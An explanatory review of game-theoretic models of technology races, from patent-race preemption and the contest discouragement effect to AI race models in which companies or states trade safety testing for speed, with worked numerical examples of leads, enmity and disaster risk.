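# When a Lead in AI Development Deters Rivals from Rushing, and When It Fails To

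## Races, leads and two ways to deter a rival

In a technology race, several parties develop the same technology, and the party that is first, or ahead, gains a large advantage. Economists have studied such races since the late 1970s, mostly focusing on firms and patents. Since 2013, a smaller body of work has applied the same tools to artificial intelligence, where the parties are AI companies or states and a badly tested system might harm everyone, including its developer. Some of this work examines how rivals respond when one party is visibly ahead. They may decide that the race is lost and slow down, or that only a reckless move still gives them a chance of winning.

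In the simplest case, two companies are building a powerful AI system, and one, the leader, is a few months ahead of the other, the laggard. The distance between them is the lead, or gap. Both know who is ahead, and each can release sooner by testing less. If both test in full, the leader will probably release first, but if only the laggard skips tests, it may release first, with a system that nobody yet understands well. A lead can be measured in capability or in time to the goal, and a lead that is large by one measure may be small by the other. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, measured a firm's position by how much longer it could expect to take to make the discovery if both firms bore the same costs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine computing power, research progress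 and GDP into a single capability gap between states.

Rushed deployment means putting a system to use before learning to make it as safe as waiting would allow, as when a company skips tests to release early. The term compares a system now with the same system later, so a developer can rush a fairly safe system or hold back a dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two competing states. In each period, a state may deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn. The more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. That danger disappears only at the top level of knowledge.

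Disaster risk is the chance of such a shared catastrophe, and models differ on where it comes from. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), it comes only from the winner's system. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the winning system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and depends only on the most advanced firm's technology level. A firm well behind the frontier can therefore add danger only by pushing the leader to advance or by overtaking it.

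How much risk a party will accept depends on its enmity, meaning how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a shared disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a payoff of 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as disaster. Both they and Stafford and colleagues exclude cases where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. To illustrate enmity, Stafford and colleagues use the example of a new American weapon, which Britain would hardly trade safety for speed to match, while Russia might. Enmity in this sense need not involve dislike, since a founder who believes that a competitor would handle the technology badly also has a high *e*.

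### Discouragement and threat

In much military writing, deterrence means a threat. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, quotes the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who define deterrence as "dissuasion by means of threat". It also gives a broader definition by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in which to deter is to persuade an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Under this definition, deterrence does not require a threat.

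A lead can deter a rival even when the leader has threatened nothing. If the laggard would have to spend billions and would probably still finish second, it may hold back because competing is no longer worthwhile. *Dynamic contests* (2010) describes this "discouragement effect" in races, tugs-of-war, elimination contests and repeated fights over incumbency, and uses it to explain why contestants often spend far less in total than the prize is worth. The effect can also bring violent conflict in the early rounds, followed by long quiet. But being far behind is not always enough to make a party quit. *Keep on Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) models a series of contests in which each win gives an advantage in the next. The laggard's expected effort always exceeds its rival's at some stage, most likely when it is at a large disadvantage or when the series is nearly over.

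In deterrence by threat, a rival holds back to avoid punishment, sabotage or retaliation. In an AI race, a leader can threaten a laggard that rushes, and a laggard can threaten a leader that pulls too far ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite two proposals for keeping the United States and China cooperative by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. The threat need not involve force. In some versions of their own model, two firms keep to a slower pace because each expects that speeding up would set off a race between them.

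Military theorists also distinguish denial, which makes an action fail, from punishment, which harms the actor even when the action succeeds. Discouragement is much like denial, because the laggard holds back from a rush that would probably not win. But a defender who practices denial places forces on a border to stop an attack, whereas an AI developer usually builds its lead for other reasons and discourages the laggard as a by-product. The effect can also disappear without anyone deciding to withdraw it, for example when the laggard finds a faster training method.

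### What a laggard can do

A laggard that sees the gap can respond in four ways. The first is to give up, either by leaving the race or by cutting its investment to a level that cannot win. The classic case is Fudenberg and colleagues' 1983 patent race model, in which, under some conditions, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to make the laggard give up.

A laggard can also wait, continuing its research but not deploying a risky system unless it catches up. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard does this when the rivals are only moderately hostile or when the laggard is not very capable. Waiting can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. From outside, a laggard that is waiting looks the same for some time as one that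 has given up, since neither releases anything. The leader's position differs, however, because a waiting laggard may still catch up.

The laggard can instead gamble on an unsafe system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts this when hostility is high and the laggard is close enough to the leader's level. Stafford and colleagues compare the situation to the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to take an illegal short cut if the officials have a good chance of catching them, and runners far behind accept that they have lost. The temptation is greatest for those in between, who can win only by cheating. A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may also take more risk itself.

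The last response is for the laggard to attack, using sabotage or force to slow the leader down instead of speeding up. Most race models leave this option out, so a prediction that the laggard will "drop out" often means only that it will stop competing by ordinary means.

### Equilibrium, with and without empty threats

The models predict a laggard's response using a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Equilibria are stable, but they are not necessarily good outcomes, and there can be more than one.

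Here is how this works for the two companies, using invented numbers. A safe win is worth 100 to either company, a safe win by its rival is worth 60 (an enmity of 0.4), and a disaster is worth 0. If the winner rushed, its system causes a disaster one time in five. The leader wins four times in five when both companies rush or both are careful, and always when only it rushes. A laggard that rushes against a careful leader wins three times in five. The table gives the average payoffs, rounded, with the leader's first.

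| | Laggard tests in full | Laggard rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader tests in full** | 92, 68 | 69, 72 |
| **Leader rushes** | 80, 48 | 74, 54 |

Suppose both companies are testing. The leader would not switch to rushing, because its payoff would fall from 92 to 80, but the laggard would, because its payoff would rise from 68 to 72. The leader would then do better to rush too (74 against 69), and the laggard would have no reason to return to testing (54 against 48). The only equilibrium is for both to rush. Each company is then worse off than if both had tested, and one such race in five ends in disaster. *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler's presentation of the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, gave trade wars and pollution as other cases in which individually rational choices produce a collectively irrational result.

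If cutting corners helps the laggard less, so that a rushing laggard beats a careful leader only three times in ten, rushing is worth 66 to the laggard, less than the 68 it gets from testing. The leader now prefers to test whatever the laggard does, so both test without either threatening the other.

Lower enmity has a different effect. If the laggard in the original table values a safe win by the leader at 80, it gets 84 from testing and 80 from rushing against a careful leader, so two careful companies stay careful. But two rushing companies also keep rushing, because neither gains by testing alone. Roussel and colleagues use "Trust" for situations like this, in which both sides would rather pause together than race together, but each fears being the only one to pause.

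When several equilibria exist, some may rest on bluff. Suppose a patent race can support one firm but not two, and the firm that is behind commits to continuing whatever happens. If the leader takes this commitment as given, its best reply is to quit, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium in which the follower drives the leader out. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that followers can preempt leaders in this way once such commitments are allowed. But if the leader stayed in, the follower would lose money by continuing and would want to quit.

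Selten's idea of subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. A threat is therefore credible only if the party that made it would want to carry it out when the time came. For example, a leader's threat to wreck a rival's data centers if the rival rushes is credible only if wrecking them would still serve the leader after the rival had rushed.

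A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current position, meaning the facts about the past that still affect what the parties can do or gain. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the position is each firm's capability and the level of capability that safety knowledge can currently handle. A rival's broken promise from last year matters only if the breach changed one of these quantities. Maskin and Tirole sum up this principle as "Bygones are bygones". The restriction usually leaves fewer equilibria and so gives sharper predictions. It also rules out arrangements that depend on memory, such as a pact under which two firms hold back until one cheats and then race permanently, even if the cheating left their positions unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study both kinds of equilibrium.

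Maskin and Tirole also quote the economist Ariel Rubinstein's doubt about strategies that ignore history. In a bargaining game, such strategies imply that a player who has seen an opponent make an unexpectedly high demand seventeen times in a row will still not expect it the next time. They reply that this example describes players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the version of the concept made for such players lets beliefs change with behavior. AI developers are seldom sure of each other's intentions, so a model that assumes they are may miss how a reputation for haste or caution develops.

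### From patents to AI

The first patent-race models, by Glenn Loury (1979), Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), and Lee and Wilde (1980), related competition to the speed and intensity of research. In most of this early work a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of discovery, so no firm could pull ahead, and Fudenberg and colleagues objected that such a contest was not really a race. Their 1983 paper let firms accumulate experience and respond to each other's progress, and Harris and Vickers developed the subject further in 1985 and 1987. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues produced the first model of an AI race, often cited in its 2016 journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, which added a choice of safety level and the risk of a shared disaster. Each team in that model chooses only once. The 2022 models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let states choose again in every period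 as their knowledge grows. In 2026 Fudenberg and Andrew Koh returned to firms that observe and respond to each other, this time with research that endangers them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, builds on the same line of work and treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism.

Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of a shared disaster restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it need not, however large the disaster. Catastrophe strikes both sides whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a party compares its options, and the party chooses based on its fear of being second. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Much seems to depend on whether one party's restraint changes the danger it faces. Holding back adds little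 safety if the rival will release an untested system regardless, but it may add a great deal if the rival sees the pause and responds with its own. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a similar position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, saying he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get.

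## How a small lead can make a rival give up

In 1983, Fudenberg and colleagues described a patent race between two equally able firms, one of which began its research slightly earlier. Under certain conditions the later firm gives up at once, even if it is only a day behind and would have won almost half the time if it had kept racing. Economists call this ε-preemption because mathematicians use the Greek letter ε (epsilon) for an arbitrarily small quantity.

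Earlier models by Dasgupta and Stiglitz and by Gilbert and Newbery had already produced this outcome, but progress in those models was certain, so a firm that started behind would unsurprisingly quit. In the 1983 model, discovery depends partly on luck, and the firm that is behind still quits even though it has a real chance of winning.

### Experience and the chance of discovery

In this model, a firm either does research at a fixed cost *c* per year or does none. Its experience is the total time it has spent on research. Experience determines, and raises, the firm's discovery rate μ, the chance per year that it makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. If the patent is worth *V*, a firm doing research gains μ*V* − *c* per year on average. This is negative at first, when a discovery is unlikely, and positive later, so a firm accepts early losses to improve its later odds.

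In this model, neither firm can speed up its progress by spending more, so a leader that keeps working always has more experience than the laggard and a better chance of making the discovery next. The laggard may still get lucky and win, but Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" only when the laggard overtakes the leader in experience and becomes the favorite. The leader can prevent that just by continuing to work.

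Four conditions together produce preemption by a small lead:

- One firm working alone can expect a profit.
- Two firms that both persist until the discovery cannot.
- The leader can be sure of keeping its lead.
- Neither firm can commit itself in advance to continuing whatever happens.

The model also assumes that the firms always know each other's position, and that a firm that stops cannot come back.

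### A race with numbers

Suppose that research costs 1 a year, in millions of dollars, and that the prize is worth 10. During its first 6 years of research a firm cannot succeed. After that its discovery rate is 0.5 a year, so the discovery takes 2 more years on average. (The model has a smooth rise in the discovery rate, and it discounts future money. A sudden jump and no discounting keep the arithmetic short.)

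A firm working alone expects to spend 8 over 8 years and win 10, for a profit of 2. If two firms start together and neither quits, their combined discovery rate after the 6 years is 1 a year, so their race lasts 7 years on average. Each firm expects to spend 7 for an even chance of winning 10, which is an expected loss of 2.

One firm now has a head start of half a year. The table shows what each firm could expect at three moments. It counts only future costs and gains, because neither firm can recover money it has already spent.

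| | Laggard starts | Leader breaks even | Laggard breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader's experience, in years** | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| **Laggard's experience, in years** | 0 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| **Leader's profit if both persist** | −0.6 | 0 | +2.2 |
| **Laggard's profit if both persist** | −2.8 | −2.2 | 0 |
| **Leader's profit if the laggard quits** | +2.5 | +3.1 | +5.3 |

When the laggard starts, both firms would lose money if neither ever quit, so the laggard might hope that the leader will quit first. But once the leader has about 1.1 years of experience, it can expect to break even, and after that to profit, even if the laggard never quits. The leader will then certainly stay, so the laggard, which still expects to lose about 2.2, would have to quit.

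The rest follows by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and reasoning back from it. Just before the 1.1-year mark, the leader knows that its rival is about to quit, leaving it with no competitor and an expected profit of 3.1, so it will not leave. The laggard can work this out too, so it has no reason to stay until the mark and quits earlier. The same reasoning applies to the moment before that, and so on back to the laggard's first day, so the laggard never starts. In this example the leader would stay even if the laggard did hold on for those first months, because nobody can make the discovery that early and the laggard's presence does the leader no harm.

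Fudenberg and colleagues present the general case as a chart, with the leader's experience on one axis and the laggard's on the other. Each firm has a break-even curve, the set of positions at which its expected profit would be zero if both firms persisted. While both do research, their position moves along a diagonal that starts on the leader's axis, at the size of its head start. The diagonal always crosses the leader's break-even curve before the laggard's. The laggard would have to quit between the two crossings, however short that interval is, and by backward induction it therefore quits at the start of the race. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

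The size of the lead therefore hardly matters. A leader that is one day ahead breaks even after almost two years of research. If the laggard persisted at that point, it would win 49.9 percent of the time and expect to lose only about 0.14 percent of the prize, but that loss is enough to make it quit. With a lead of more than about nine months, no induction is necessary, because the leader can expect a profit from the laggard's first day onward even if the laggard never leaves.

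The timing of the lead matters much more. Suppose both firms had somehow got past the point in the last column of the table, where the leader has 3.3 years of experience and the laggard 2.8. Both would then expect to gain by continuing, so neither would quit. The laggard would already have paid for nearly half of the unproductive years, and finishing would be worth the remaining cost. The same half-year gap at the start would have kept it out of the race. For AI, this suggests that a lead should discourage a company that has yet to build its data centers more than one that has already paid for them.

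### Research in stages

Research often proceeds in steps, and a firm that is behind may still finish one of them first. Fudenberg and colleagues' second model divides the race into two stages. A firm must first make a preliminary invention, such as the basic concept of a research program, and then develop it into something it can patent. Both firms learn immediately when either completes the first stage.

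Suppose that research still costs 1 a year and the prize is still 10, and that a firm completes the first stage at a rate of 0.15 a year and the second at 0.5 a year. One firm alone would expect a profit of 1.3. Two firms that both persisted to the end would expect to lose 0.1 each so, as before, they cannot both expect to profit by staying in.

This time both firms enter. The firm that wins the first stage expects a further profit of 8 if its rival then leaves. The rival does leave, because finishing the stage to catch up would cost it another 6.7 on average, and being level is worth only 4. Since each firm will quit if it loses the first stage, each expects a profit of 0.67 from competing in it. Now suppose one firm has slightly more experience, which raises its first-stage rate to 0.16. The less experienced firm still expects a profit of 0.65, so it stays in. It has a nearly 50% chance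 of winning the stage, in which case the more experienced firm quits.

Dividing the race into stages does not always keep the laggard in it. When experience matters in the first stage but not in the second, the costs and rates determine whether the laggard quits at the start, competes until a certain date and then quits, or keeps going unless the leader finishes the first stage early enough. The laggard also gains more by making the preliminary invention early, because the leader still has most of the first stage ahead of it and quits. Later on, the leader may be experienced enough to continue.

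Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, built a similar two-stage race but let firms choose how hard to work. They found that the laggard quits if the lowest cost of catching up exceeds the value of being level in the final stage. That value is always less than half the prize, since the two firms share the chance of winning and both are still paying for research. A firm may therefore sensibly enter a race and drop out as soon as it falls behind.

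In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the leader always works harder than the laggard, and both speed up if the laggard catches up. A firm that has just taken the lead has a reason to work harder, because it is closer to the prize, and a reason to ease off, because its rival may slow down or leave. In most of the computer simulations in which the laggard stayed in the race, the leader sped up and the laggard slowed down. The laggard never worked harder after falling behind in those simulations, although Grossman and Shapiro could construct cases in which it would.

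### Rivals who see each other late

A laggard can also overtake if the leader learns of its moves too late. In the third model of the 1983 paper, a firm needs a fixed number of steps to reach the discovery, and luck plays no part. In each period it can rest, walk one step or sprint two. Sprinting costs more than twice as much as walking, so a firm with no competitor would walk. Each firm sees the other's move only after the period ends, and by then the laggard may have caught up.

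What a laggard does depends on the gap:

- If it is two or more steps behind, it quits. Even a sprint would leave it at least one step behind a walking leader.
- If it is one step behind and the finish is not too far away, it sometimes sprints and sometimes quits, and the leader sometimes sprints and sometimes walks.
- If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both sprint.

The unpredictable behavior in the middle case is easiest to see at the end of the race. Suppose that the leader needs one more step and the laggard two, with a prize of 20, a cost of 1 for walking and a cost of 3 for sprinting. If the leader sprints, it wins for certain. If it walks while the laggard sprints, they arrive together and a coin toss decides. If the leader expected the laggard to quit, it would walk to save money, but then the laggard should sprint. If it expected the laggard to sprint, it would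 sprint too, and then the laggard should quit. In equilibrium both therefore choose at random, with the leader sprinting 70 percent of the time and the laggard quitting 80 percent of the time. The laggard catches up in 6 percent of cases, and its average profit is zero.

Fudenberg and colleagues considered these intermediate outcomes more plausible than either extreme in the earlier literature, where firms competed hard to the end or the smallest lead decided the race. Rivals compete vigorously when they are close, but a laggard that is too far behind drops out. The gap at which a laggard still competes depends on how long firms take to learn of each other's moves. Halving that delay halves the gap. As the delay approaches zero, an arbitrarily small lead is again enough to make the laggard drop out.

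In this model, better information about rivals favors the leader, because the leader can respond to a rival's sprint before it succeeds. That may not describe AI companies well, since they often keep their newest systems private for a time. The model also finds a laggard's position to be worth nothing, but Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a laggard can expect a positive profit if discovery is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough.

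### Who gives up, and when effort peaks

In these models the two firms are equally able and value the prize equally, so they differ only in position. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) lets them differ in other ways too. Two players take turns moving toward a finishing line, and each chooses how much effort to put into every move. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it turns effort into progress, and how far it has to go. A player that is behind can therefore still make its rival give up if it values the prize enough.

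The winner in this model often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects it only on the first move, if at all, when the players are nearly equal in strength. Whoever moves first then jumps so far ahead that the rival has no reason to keep competing, and finishes at its own pace.

The two economists also considered an established monopolist whose only interest in the new patent is keeping a challenger from getting it. This monopolist is in a very strong position because it only has to be ready to outdo any attempt by the challenger, without having to win the patent itself. A challenger that knows this may never try, even if it is closer to the patent, more efficient and keener to win. The AI counterpart would be a party with high enmity, which might discourage a rival that is ahead of it.

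Uncertainty makes the laggard's response more gradual. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), extra effort raises the chance of completing the next stage. The leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap closes. One version of the model can be solved exactly. In that version, the winner is the first player to get a set number of stages ahead, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The table gives each player's effort as a percentage of what it would be if they were level.

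| Stages ahead | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 13 | 80% |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | 89% |

The laggard never quits entirely here, but its effort is close to zero by the time it is three stages behind. The leader's effort also falls steeply as the gap grows. At a gap of two stages, the players' combined effort is less than a third of what it was when they were level.

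*Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a paper on contests in which progress is partly random, divides the patent-race literature into two groups by outcome. In one, a slight lead makes the rival drop out immediately. In the other, which economists call increasing dominance, the laggard keeps going but tends to fall further behind. The difference matters considerably to the leader because a rival that has dropped out cannot return in these models, while one that is slowing down can still have a run of luck.

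### The discouragement effect

Contest theorists have found the same pattern outside patent races. In *Dynamic contests*, the economist Kai Konrad explains it with a match in which the prize goes to the first player to win a given number of battles. The player that puts more effort into a battle wins it, and neither player can recover the effort it used.

Suppose two players each need one more win. They compete so fiercely that their combined spending equals the whole prize on average, so neither can expect to gain anything. A player that needs two wins against a rival that needs one therefore does not fight, because winning the next battle would only bring it to that level position, which is worth nothing. So when both players need two wins, the next battle in effect settles the match, and both spend as heavily as if it were the last.

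If AI developers believed that even a small lead would decide their race, they might likewise compete less once one of them had it, but each would have a stronger reason to get it first.

The effect is weaker if the player that spends less can still win. In another version of the match, a player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the total spending on that battle. When both players need one more win, the match is now worth a quarter of the prize to each. If the leader needs one win and the laggard needs two, the laggard therefore has a quarter of the prize to gain from the next battle, and the leader has three quarters. The laggard still fights, though not very hard, and wins that battle one time in four. Together the players spend about 19 percent of the prize's value on it, compared with 50 percent when both need one more win.

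Prizes for single battles also keep trailing competitors trying. A tennis player who is losing a final, for example, may still prefer to lose by three sets to two than by three to none. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) cites such intermediate prizes, along with uncertainty about the cost of effort, as ways to sustain effort in a long contest. An AI company earns intermediate prizes if it can sell each new model on the way to a more distant goal.

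Laboratory results fit the general pattern, in which competition weakens as the gap grows, better than the extreme case, in which a tiny lead makes the rival give up. In a patent-race experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort was highest when players were level. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports that second-stage bids were lower when the head start was larger, but only when the head start was not too small, and the effect was weaker than the theory predicts. Laggards who had already spent more also tended to bid more, although they could not recover that money. Both findings run against preemption by a tiny lead, which requires players to respond to the smallest disadvantage and ignore what they have already spent.

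More fundamentally, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) conclude in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation in contests where each player chooses its effort only once. Economists often argue that a weaker player tries less, which lets the stronger one relax, so total effort falls. They show that common models can give the opposite result. In one of their examples, the weaker player does cut its effort, but the stronger one raises its own by more. Studies of competitors facing a superstar are also mixed, finding worse performance in golf and chess but better performance in sprinting and swimming.

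Their criticism applies to models in which each side makes a single choice, such as the AI race of Armstrong and colleagues. In these models, a wider gap in ability does not necessarily reduce total effort. The criticism does not apply to the 1983 model or Konrad's match, in which the laggard quits because of what it expects to happen later.

### Prizes and costs

Whether a small lead makes a rival give up depends heavily on the size of the prize. In the numerical example of the one-stage race, no firm enters for a prize below 8, because even a firm without a rival expects to spend 8. If the prize is above 14, two firms that are level can both expect a profit, and a tiny lead no longer drives either of them out. An arbitrarily small lead therefore makes the rival give up only when the prize is between 8 and 14. A half-year lead raises the upper limit to about 17.

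If the prize were 100, no lead would be long enough to make the laggard give up. Even if the leader had completed its 6 unproductive years before the laggard began, the laggard would have about one chance in forty of winning and would expect a small profit from trying. Many people who worry about an AI race believe the prize would be enormous. If they are right, a laggard could rationally continue at odds that would make it give up in an ordinary patent race.

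That conclusion, however, assumes a fixed pace of research. If money can buy speed, a larger prize also gives the leader more reason to defend its position. In the model with sprints and delayed information, raising the prize makes close rivals compete for longer, but a laggard two or more steps behind still quits. In Konrad's match, where the higher spender always wins the battle, spending grows in proportion to the prize and the laggard is just as discouraged. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, where firms can buy speed with diminishing returns, a laggard is most likely to quit when the prize is small and the fixed costs are large. So a very large prize keeps a distant laggard in the race mainly when the leader cannot easily protect its lead by spending more.

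A lower research cost, like a larger prize, can keep a laggard in the race. In the one-stage example, if research cost less than about 0.58 a year instead of 1, the laggard half a year behind would expect a profit and would stay. Anything that lowers the cost of following, such as copying the leader's published methods, therefore makes the lead less discouraging even if the gap stays the same.

A small lead makes a rival give up only if second place is also worth little. Suppose the loser collects 5, half as much as the winner, provided it is still in the race when the winner finishes. The laggard that is half a year behind then expects a profit of 0.2 from continuing, so it does not quit. Patent races are close to winner-take-all because a firm that finishes second may be barred from using its own discovery, but markets for AI may not be. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms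 that earn profits throughout the race, with each firm earning more when its own technology is better and less when its rivals' technology is better. A firm that is behind in such a market would lose some income by giving up.

Sharing the winner's gains need not keep a laggard in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers windfall clauses, under which the winner of an AI race would give part of its gains to others, and finds a share large enough to remove the incentive to race. The effect of a reward seems to depend on whether a party has to keep competing to be paid. A reward for finishing second gives the laggard a reason to stay in the race, while a share it receives in any case only makes losing less painful.

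None of the patent and contest models includes safety. A firm decides whether to compete and sometimes how hard, and at worst it loses the money it spent. A laggard that quits will release nothing, safe or unsafe. But the leader may spend the time it has gained on testing or something else, and a laggard that stays in may test its system thoroughly or hardly at all.

Adding safety could also undo the result. Suppose one of the 6 unproductive years in the example consists of tests that a firm could skip. A laggard half a year behind could then skip them and be half a year ahead. The leader could no longer be sure of keeping its lead by working steadily, so the laggard would have no compelling reason to quit.

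## How much safety the leader keeps when the gap is known

If a team can save time by skipping tests, a laggard can catch up without doing better research. The leader then has to decide how much testing it can do and still stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues model this decision. In their model, when everyone knows the gap, the laggard never overtakes the leader, however small the gap is, but a small gap leaves the leader with almost no safety.

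### Capability, safety and score

In this model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, the chance that its system would work without causing a disaster. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. As before, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

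Going from no precautions to complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by one point, and μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, the difference in ability between two teams usually separates their scores by more than a point, so a team that drops all its precautions will seldom change the result. If μ is 0.1, the less careful team will usually win, whatever its ability. Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher μ reduces disaster risk, and that teams take no precautions when μ is close to 0. They suggest steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

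### The price of keeping the laggard behind

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can draw level only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, and must go slightly lower to win. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ, the chance that its system works. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's system works with probability *s* and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. The laggard therefore stays behind if

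(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader kept a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win with a level of 0.4. That would be worth more than the 0.3 it would get from staying behind, so it would overtake. If the leader went down to 0.4, the laggard would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth no more than losing. The table shows the same gap at three levels of enmity.

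| Enmity | Leader's safety | Disaster risk | Laggard's payoff from overtaking | Laggard's payoff from staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The lead deters the laggard in all three cases, but the leader gives up some safety to do it. To be completely safe, the leader needs a gap at least as large as the enmity, *e*. When enmity is 1, that gap is a full point, enough for the leader to take every precaution and still match a laggard that takes none.

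The leader's expected payoff equals its safety level, so it is five times as high when enmity is 0.2 as when enmity is 1. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to make its victory more acceptable to the laggard. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the winner must give half the prize to causes that both teams value 80 percent as much as winning the money themselves. The teams then behave as if enmity were about 0.28. The leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72 and its expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it gives away half the prize if it wins.

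Deterrence here differs from that in the 1983 patent race, where the laggard saves money by quitting. In this model, quitting saves nothing, and the laggard stays close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalize the model and also work out the laggard's safety level. When the gap Δ is smaller than *e*, the laggard's safety level is Δ below the leader's, so their scores are level and the leader only just wins. If the laggard were any more careful, the leader could be more careful too, and the laggard would then have a reason to overtake. Both teams therefore end up with unsafe systems, although only the winner's can cause a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions.

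### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, all capabilities are public. The table gives the disaster risk for two teams, before anyone knows how capable they will turn out to be.

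| | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 1, μ = 4 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any capability** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Each team knows its own** | 1/3 (33%) | 8% | 56% |
| **All capabilities are public** | 5/12 (42%) | 23% | 42% |

In the first column, two teams that know nothing both choose complete safety. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.50. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55 percent of the time, but its system would fail one time in ten, and its payoff would fall to 0.49. If μ were 1 instead of 2, cutting safety would change the winner more often, and the risk would be 50 percent even though both teams still knew nothing.

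A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability (still with *e* = 1 and μ = 2). Suppose its capability is 1 and its rival follows the same rule. With a safety level of 0.5, the team wins half the time and its expected payoff is 0.25. A safety level of 0.6 would reduce its chance of winning to 40 percent, and 0.4 would raise it to 60 percent, but in both cases the expected payoff would fall to 0.24. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

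When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the gap instead. The average gap is also 2/3, but safety cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 1.5 makes the leader no safer than a gap of 1. This cap lowers the average safety from 2/3 to 7/12.

Knowing each other's capabilities makes disaster more likely in some races and less likely in others. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own, the leader assumes it is probably well ahead and keeps a safety level of 0.95, so the risk of disaster is 5 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk is 90 percent. With capabilities of 1 and 0.2, making them public reduces the risk from 50 to 20 percent.

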